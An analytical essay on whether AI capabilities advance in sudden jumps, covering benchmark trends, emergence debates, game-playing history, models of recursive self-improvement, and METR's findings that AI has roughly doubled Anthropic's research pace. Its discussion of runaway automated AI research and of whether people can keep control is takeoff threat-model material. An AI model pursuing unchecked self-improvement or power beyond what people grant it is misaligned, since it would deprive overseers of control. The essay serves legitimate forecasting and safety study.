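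For AI, then, it makes more sense to measure jumps in months of progress. The best series for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 in April 2026. At that rate, the best score would reach 167 by 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 167.

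The earlier records followed the trend almost as closely. Eleven models set a new record between January 2025 and June 2026, and none reached its score as much as two months earlier than the previous record and the trend would have predicted. But most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the test would miss a jump of less than two or three months.

The clearest jump in the series came in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. Between June and December the record rose from 130.0 to 142.7. Models without this training were improving by 6 points a year. At that rate the record would have risen by 3 points, and the other 9.7 points equal 19 months of progress. The rate of progress also changed permanently, as Grace's observation would suggest. Epoch AI dates the change to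 April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster.

A second, smaller jump may have happened in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page about an older model, lists the best score on the index as 173. That is six points above Astra's score, while the trend predicts a rise of fewer than four points over the three months to early December. The new record therefore came two to five months ahead of the trend, depending on which autumn release set it. Some of the six-point difference may come from Epoch's recalculation of every model's score whenever it adds new results.

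### Five points on the index and sixty on a benchmark

Scores on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 rose much more sharply over the same summer. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found that the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

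Both results can be right because benchmark scores track ability only within a limited range. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its index. At the bottom of the curve, a model can improve a great deal and still fail nearly every task. In the steep middle, a slightly better model passes many more tasks. At the top, scores have almost no room to rise.

Two points are enough to draw a rough version of the curve for ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on the benchmark, has an ECI score of 155, and Astra has an ECI score of 167.

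| ECI score | Expected score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 160 | 5% |
| 165 | 39% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 175 | 99% |

A year of progress at the ordinary rate of 14 points is enough to raise the benchmark score from 3% to 97%. The curve predicts 11% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, but the uncertainty in that model's ECI score is large enough to explain the difference.

Whether Astra's result was a jump depends on the scale. A straight line through the March and July scores predicts 40% for September, so Astra's score came about three months early. But a straight line is the wrong shape for a score that must stay between 0% and 100%. The usual alternative is to plot the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. On that scale, the line through the same two scores predicts 66%, so Astra's score came slightly late. Neither answer deserves much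 confidence, because two points make a very poor trend. More data would not make the two scales agree in general.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on this benchmark. ARC Prize published that score and the 62.7% on the same day, for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each situation and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserved the state of its reasoning from one request to the next. A chart running from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September would therefore make a gain from the harness look like an improvement in the model.

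The higher score still matters. Astra's reasoning was good enough to solve nearly every environment, but it couldn't do so until the software stopped discarding its train of thought. Similarly, early planes were fast enough to beat ocean liners but couldn't cross the ocean. An improvement like this needs no new model, so it could arrive at any time, without the usual signs such as a large training run.

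### A hundred steps in a row

These curves are steep in the middle partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing such a task follows the same formula that LeCun applied to the words in an answer.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
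| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong and its error rate halves every six months. Its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 0.6% to 8% in the first six months, then to 28%, 53% and 73% over the next three six-month periods. Someone who looks only at finished tasks will see little progress and then a rapid rise, even though the error rate falls steadily. An agent that corrects its own mistakes, as Claude did with Lean, would reach the rapid rise sooner.

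In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether ability advances in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities that larger models had but small models lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

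Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created the apparent jumps. More than 92% of the claimed cases in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. An answer of several digits is right only if every digit is right, so it behaves like the tasks in the table. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the sudden improvements in arithmetic became gradual. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

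The argument shows convincingly that forecasters can see an ability coming if they track partial credit. It does less to show that sudden changes don't matter. A proof with one false step among 100 is invalid, and a chemical synthesis that fails at the last stage doesn't produce the intended compound. People usually want the whole result from a scientist, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the relevant measure.

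Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even with gradual scoring rules. David Owen of Epoch AI found in the same year that average scores across tasks are much easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much compute, his predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average of a group of difficult tasks and by 18 for a typical individual task. The ECI and ARC-AGI-3 show the same contrast.

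### From beginner to champion

Bensinger expects AI to take between no time and a few years to go from the level of human scientists to well beyond it. Games provide the longest record of how AI has crossed the range of human ability.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | Over 30 years |
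| Draughts | Beginner to better than the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength based on game results. A program from 1957 played at around 800, the level of a beginner, though the source for that rating is weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any rating a human has ever had. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match did not show that it was the stronger player overall.

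Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on their way to the world champion's level. From 2006 to 2020 the best rating rose by about 47 points a year, to 3558. The programs' rate of improvement therefore changed little as they passed the world champion.

Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, although Go is the usual counterexample to gradual progress. They were already as good as strong amateurs in 2011. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional in an even match, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the end of the crossing in 2017, because a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten the top-ranked player in May.

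Spending on hardware also explains part of AlphaGo's leap. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. A trend that doesn't account for hardware will show a jump whenever a rich company enters a field previously left to hobbyists.

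AI Impacts (2020) gives three years for recognising images, so the fastest crossing in the table took about a sixteenth as long as the slowest. The length of the range explains part of this. A beginner at chess is far below a professional, while Bensinger's threshold, a productive scientist, is already near the top of human ability. Professional level in chess is a rating of about 2200, and at 43 points a year programs needed about 16 years to rise from there to 2902.

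AI's resources also grow much faster now than in the chess era. Computers then doubled in power roughly every two years, which gives 8 doublings in 16 years, or 16 if better programs contributed as much as better machines. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings, so 8 to 16 doublings would take about two to four and a half years. The conversion is crude, because nobody knows whether extra computing improves performance in science the way it did in chess. If it holds, it supports Bensinger's view of how long the crossing would last, but not his view that it would be sudden, since chess programs covered the same distance without a jump.

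AI progressed even faster in mathematics, mastering FrontierMath's hardest problems in only 14 months, although scores on that benchmark also rise steeply in the middle of their range. The laboratory sciences have no equivalent of an Elo rating, so nobody can say how far apart average and outstanding researchers are in those fields.

### The prediction error of OpenAI's models

Large leaps on benchmarks might come from small gains in something more basic, and prediction error is a natural candidate. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures the model's prediction error by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, averaged over a long text. A lower value means better predictions.

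In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this measure for the company's base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen. With natural logarithms, which are standard for this purpose, the measure can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

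| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| OpenAI's model for open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking proofs |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model at about 0.76, and then came one after another. A modest change in prediction error accompanied an abrupt change in what the models could prove, but may not have caused it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time, so another improvement could have been the cause. Rival companies' models soon began proving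 things too, including Google's by late November, according to thezvi. This suggests that the advance did not depend on one company's secret.

Even if prediction error is the cause, it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular ability will appear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which error values. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at errors between 0.68 and 0.70 but says it doesn't know what they will be.

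The measure has also fallen unevenly over time. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of OpenAI's method of measurement. OpenAI has also changed how it divides text into tokens since GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this.

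During those three flat years, the best ECI score rose from 126 to 155. Most of that gain came from reasoning and other training that log-perplexity does not capture, so someone who tracked only prediction error would have concluded that AI had stalled, then seen a sudden leap in 2026, while the ECI continued along its trend. If log-perplexity had fallen by 0.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the further fall to about 0.82 by GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, would represent roughly nine extra years of progress at the earlier rate. That is nearly enough to count as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, though it was spread over several releases.

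The log-perplexity scale may mislead people in the future. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that limit, their scores will improve more slowly, but OpenAI expects each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. The graph could therefore flatten while the models are improving fastest.

### Continuous in what?

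In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, Rohin Shah and colleagues explicitly assume "approximate continuity", which means that general ability will not make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. They support this assumption with the history of other technologies and with evidence that general performance improves fairly predictably as models grow. It matters to their plan because gradual progress would let developers find the flaws in a safety method on slightly weaker systems first.

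Approximate continuity does not limit how fast AI ability can grow. If AI did most of the research at an AI company, research effort could grow tenfold in a few months, and ability could grow just as abruptly without violating the assumption.

The results since 2025 mostly support the assumption. Astra arrived on the ECI trend, and according to OpenAI, heavy investment explains most of the steep fall in log-perplexity. The best evidence against the assumption is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Reinforcement learning used only a tiny part of training compute then, yet it helped produce 19 months of extra progress within half a year. A new method can evidently produce progress far out of proportion to the compute it uses, at least at first.

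The assumption also covers only general ability, and an index can rise smoothly even when one decisive skill jumps. If an index were a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a model that went from zero to a perfect score on one of them would raise the index by 2.5 points, which is within the usual uncertainty of an ECI score. The ECI weights its benchmarks differently, but Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. An index also can't measure a skill that none of its benchmarks tests, such as choosing good research problems.

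At the start of December 2026, the American government and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography, the details of which were not yet public. thezvi took the news as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, and that any prediction limiting AI to a fixed list of abilities starts from a bad premise.

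The timing of releases can also make steady progress look like a series of jumps. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year, which Epoch AI calls the longest lead any model has held, and no later lead has lasted much more than three months. Frequent releases have made the steps smaller, but longer gaps would make them larger again. If the leading companies kept improving their models at the usual rate but released nothing for two years, the best public score would rise by 28 points in a day when they released their latest models. The formula would correctly give a jump of zero years, because the trend had predicted all 28 points, but people outside the companies would have had no chance to prepare for the models in between.

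## Whether reaching human-level science would set off a jump

AI's general ability has mostly followed its trend, and people who expect a jump at human level can accept that. They think the pace will change when AI reaches the level of human scientists, either because a machine that nearly worked will start to work properly or because AI will take over improving AI. Steady progress below that level can't refute these arguments, so they need to be tested separately.

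### What human weaknesses imply

In MIRI's April 2023 essay, Bensinger begins the case for a jump with how badly equipped people are for science. They can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, their working memory is tiny, and they have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Evolution never selected brains for science, whereas engineers can train AI for it. Bensinger concludes that human scientists are nowhere near the limit of what a mind can do, and that AI will overtake them much as AlphaGo overtook the best Go players.

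The premises are hard to dispute, but they are about how far AI can go, while the conclusion is about how fast it will get there. Chess programs also had plenty of room to improve beyond the world champion, and they improved at about the same rate before and after they passed him. AI had some of these advantages long before it could do science. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, so the trend already includes the effect of that advantage.

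A better argument for Bensinger's view is that AI's abilities are uneven. A machine becomes STEM-level only when its weakest important skill is good enough. Suppose that skill is working out why an experiment failed. By the time AI can do that as well as a good chemist, it will probably prove theorems and analyse data far better than any chemist. The first STEM-level system could therefore outperform human scientists as soon as it appears, as Bensinger expects, even if none of its abilities improved suddenly.

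He also points out that training a model takes far more compute than running it. If 100,000 chips train a model and each copy needs ten chips, the company can run 10,000 copies the day after training ends. A field with 10,000 researchers would double its workforce overnight. But the company could already run about 10,000 copies of the previous model. The gain is large only if the previous model was much worse at science, which gradualists deny.

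Bensinger's last argument is that any one of several advantages, such as speed, mathematical skill or better use of hardware, might be enough to carry AI past human scientists. AI would stay near their level only if every advantage fell short. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 97%. This is a good argument against a long plateau at human level, but a gradualist doesn't have to predict a plateau, because AI could pass through the human range at its existing rate of progress.

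### The last tenth of a machine

Nate Soares argues that having 90% of the understanding needed to build a machine does not give you 90% of the machine. Nuclear reactors are a good example. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and engineers call the average number of further splits *k*. The chain reaction dies out when *k* is 0.99, but grows until something stops it when *k* is 1.01. An engineer who has raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.99 has done nearly all the work, but the reactor still produces almost no power. If general intelligence is like that, AI could remain mediocre at science until somebody finds the last insight.

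Paul Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. A slightly worse version is usually easier to make and still useful, so anyone who predicts a jump has to explain why nobody built it or why it was useless. One possible explanation is that hardly anyone was trying. That may have been true of computer Go before AlphaGo, but AI research now attracts enormous investment. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano also said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump.

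The history of language models mostly supports Christiano. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than first working out its abilities from a theory, so they have been building partly capable machines for years with only partial understanding. Soares's argument still applies to methods nobody has found yet. The reasoning models of 2024 produced about 19 months' worth of progress in half a year, and a way for models to keep learning on the job might do something similar. That would be a jump, but far smaller than one from useless to superhuman.

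### Apes and people

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is human evolution. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and share most of its design. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, yet only humans have learned to make fire and travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that if small changes to a brain can make that much difference, small changes to an AI might too.

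Christiano answers that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for science. For most of their history, a talent for technology contributed little to either. Once that talent began to matter, it improved quickly. A breeder who had selected apes for toolmaking from the start would have seen much steadier progress. AI companies resemble the breeder because they constantly measure useful abilities and pay for whatever improves them.

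This reply is stronger for some skills than for others. Companies train AI directly for coding and mathematics, using problems that a program can mark. Nobody has a good automatic score for choosing a research question or for recognising which criticism of a paper matters. If AI acquires those skills, it may do so as a by-product of training for something else, much as people acquired the ability to do science. Going by the comparison with apes, then, a jump is most plausible in the skills that current systems lack.

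Culture weakens the comparison, though. Our species is around 300,000 years old, and modern science is only a few centuries old, so brains alone can't explain most of the gap in ability between an ape and a physicist. People also had to accumulate knowledge and pass it on. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, so AI has had much of that benefit.

### A bet on a mathematics contest

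In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term prediction they disagreed on, because someone who expects a late jump and someone who expects none can make the same forecasts for years. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

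The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have moved to at least two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. That is a modest change. The result is also better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about whether it improves in jumps, because a slightly worse version did come first, when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard the year before.

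They also disagreed about the economy. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might have little effect on output until very late, so a forecaster who waited for an economic boom as a warning might never see one.

### An all-or-nothing ability with gradual causes

On a middle view, generality may be all-or-nothing, because a mind either can build new concepts on its own earlier ones without limit or can't. But whatever produces this ability, such as the quality of the general rules a network has learned, could improve smoothly until it is good enough. Crossing that threshold need not cause a visible leap, since the new ability may be weak at first. Current models may already have crossed it.

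The case for a more dramatic change is that reaching human-level science would alter what drives progress. Until then, a system needs feedback from people or experiments to cope with anything truly new, but once it reaches that level it can build on its own ideas, so each advance helps with the next. Ability wouldn't jump at that moment, but its rate of growth might. Gradualists reply that AI research already contains such loops, because AI tools help people make better AI tools, and that the new loop need not be much stronger.

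The effect of reaching human-level science could be much stronger if existing data already contain the answers to many open questions. AI predicts protein folding better than hand-devised methods do, which suggests that people had been failing to use evidence they already had. In fields like that, a fast thinker can make progress without waiting for new experiments. But no amount of thinking can replace a clinical trial for a drug that has never been given to patients.

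### The feedback loop in one equation

AI research itself is the field where a loop would matter most. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed number of chips, and let *R* be research effort. A simple model gives the yearly growth rate of software as:

g = k · R^λ / S^β

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. While people do the research, effort depends on how many the company can hire. If AI does all of it, better software also means more or better researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes:

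g = k · S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
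| All ten together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

When λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and when λ is 0.8, each takes 15% more. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the runaway case, *S* would become infinite after 46 months, so some limit must stop the process before then. Even so, the curve rises smoothly, without a jump.

The runaway case is also hard to recognise early. Its first two doublings take 11.2 months, compared with 12.9 months in the case where progress fades. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to show such a small difference. (A λ above 1 may seem generous, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. But only the comparison with β matters, so growth would also speed up with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5.)

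The model also implies that forecasters should look for the trigger in AI research. AI could automate that research before it reaches Bensinger's threshold, so the loop might start first and then carry AI quickly over the threshold. Someone watching only the laboratory sciences would see AI go very quickly from poor to superhuman at chemistry, although the cause lay in computer science months or years earlier.

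### Chips and experiments

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas, and more software doesn't create more chips. Suppose that effort depends on labour *L* and experimental compute *C* in this way:

R = L^a · C^(1 − a)

If AI supplies the labour and the number of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(aλ − β). If labour and compute are equally important, *a* is 0.5. The exponent is then 0.5 × 1.2 − 1, or −0.4, so each doubling takes 32% longer than the last, even though the same λ of 1.2 produced a runaway before. A runaway would now require *a* to be above 0.83, which would make compute a minor input.

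Progress can continue in that case because companies keep buying chips. Once growth settles to a steady rate, software improves 1.5 times as fast as experimental compute grows, compared with 0.6 times as fast with a fixed number of human researchers instead of AI. In this example, automation makes progress permanently two and a half times as fast without starting an explosion.

A stricter bottleneck would limit the gain much more. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled why more code need not bring equally more research progress, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and each unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If AI makes coding instant, she can spend all her time on the other work, so her useful output doubles, but even a better coding agent can't raise it further. She may write eight times as much code, but most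 of it will test ideas that weren't worth testing.

### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation will be nearly complete by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Any projected date depends on the shape of the curve, which two measurements can't determine. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027, but a straight line through their log-odds reaches it in about October 2026.

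The pace of research rose much less than the index. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two but the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. A paper by 22 researchers, dated 28 September, tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

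METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its researchers had unusually good access. Over 11 weeks, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The result surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

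The estimate is also fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The drop may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

Outsiders can't check the most informative evidence because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable defence, but the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting a runaway. METR saw no major bottleneck that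 would limit progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

### From better models to faster progress

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, breaks the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he thinks the evidence shows the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second link. Progress at twice the old pace rules out the view that a lack of chips makes extra labour nearly useless, but chips could still become the limit later. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace. The third link looks slightly stronger than before, partly because reinforcement learning made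 progress easier for a time.

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But a very high figure doesn't imply a strong feedback loop. If labour really rose twelvefold and the pace of progress only doubled, then the pace rises with labour to the power of about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. If labour only doubled, the power is 1. For a given increase in pace, a larger gain in labour therefore implies that labour has a weaker effect on progress.

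OpenAI's staff gave a lower estimate of how much coding agents help. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies asked different questions, but people probably judge a trade more soberly than they estimate a multiple of their own productivity.

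Agents at OpenAI are doing much more work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At the company's public prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day, up from $1,500 in September. Yet iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for the whole field. Most of that period came before the surge in agent work, so the average may understate the recent pace, but the elevenfold rise in agent work hasn't sped up progress by nearly as much. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures of activity.

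Where the ideas came from helps to explain the difference. Researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, while models helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every core idea they named. Many thought agents had poor research taste, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

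Other evidence from the company also suggests that the remaining human work is hard to remove. Naam found that agents' 80% time horizon on the company's real tasks grew slowly between June and October. But progress can speed up before AI takes over all the work. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

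The loop is therefore real, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself. Anthropic's pace could have doubled whether λ was 0.8 or 1.2, because AI is still taking over new parts of the work, which speeds up progress at either value. Davidson thinks the long-run outcome "could go either way", but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop then fades.

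### Ten years of progress in one

Christiano's present forecast illustrates how fast a continuous takeoff could be. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. As thezvi describes his reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI development is becoming more automated, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour and compress ten years of AI progress into one. METR's recent report and AI's recent results on research problems in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind about the speed. He said his most obvious mistake over the years had been to expect much slower progress.

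At the recent trend, AI would gain 140 points on the ECI in ten years. If it made that progress in one year, it would gain about 2.7 points a week and repeat the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra roughly every 15 weeks. Someone testing the newest internal model every Monday would see a smooth, very steep line, while someone relying on public releases two months apart would see steps of about 23 points.

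This would not be a slow takeoff by Christiano's 2018 definition, because a four-year doubling of world output could hardly finish before superintelligence arrived in 2027. At recent growth rates, output takes more than 20 years to double. But he still describes the same process, in which AI that is mediocre at research helps to build AI that is better at it. He has changed his mind about the speed but has not adopted Yudkowsky's argument that a small change could suddenly make AI far more capable.

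Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a personal judgement based partly on METR's finding at one company. thezvi, in *AI #194*, thinks many people changed their forecasts too much after that report, and advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. But Christiano argued for gradual change for years, so he probably did not reach this forecast by assuming a jump.

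### What would count as a jump

Evidence of a jump would have to come from the best models that exist, including unreleased ones, because outsiders who see only the releases can easily confuse a jump with faster progress. thezvi explains that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Including Anthropic's internal models instead shows faster progress since late 2025.

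The clearest evidence for Soares and Yudkowsky's view would be a large gain from a small change. Suppose a company changes one thing in its training method, without adding compute or research labour, and the next model scores 14 points above the internal trend, a full year of progress at once. The evidence would be stronger if the new model could do most of a scientist's work and the previous one had failed at nearly all of it, even with credit for partial success. If the previous model could already do half the work, it would be the slightly worse version that Christiano expects to come first.

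In a runaway loop, progress would keep speeding up after AI was already doing nearly all the research, while companies added chips no faster than before. Until AI is doing nearly all the research, a rising pace may mean only that it is taking over more of the work. If the pace settled at two or three times the old rate, chips or experiments would have become the limit. At three times the old rate, AI would gain 42 points on the ECI in a year, about as much as it gained from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

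## Recognising the threshold when it is crossed

AI could become STEM-level without anyone agreeing that it had, and possibly without anyone outside one company knowing. People have already announced AGI several times, for different models and with different meanings of the term. Some researchers think this confusion will never clear up, because there is no single moment when AGI arrives.

### No explosion to see

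In 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other software while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen and several other commentators called it AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) asked why, if AGI is such a momentous achievement, it wasn't obvious whether somebody had built it. They think the problem is more fundamental than the differing definitions that sceptics usually point to.

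They contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, a nuclear weapon. When one explodes, nobody watching can doubt that it works, and the first ones changed a war and world politics almost at once. They argue that no particular level of AI ability has special significance, so when a system reaches AGI, nothing visible happens and the world changes little at first.

The US Army passed off the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, as an explosion at an ammunition store, and the public learned the truth three weeks later. An AI company could keep a STEM-level system private for much longer, because a data centre running one would look like any other data centre.

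Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly because diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, organisations and daily work, takes time. Companies have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity and computing took decades to spread this way. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth continued. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that a shortage of new findings isn't holding science back. If that is right, a machine as productive as a good chemist would change less than its developers expect.

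Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what people allow it to do in the world. Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require someone to grant access. People can withhold that access however capable the system becomes, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no critical point at which control must fail.

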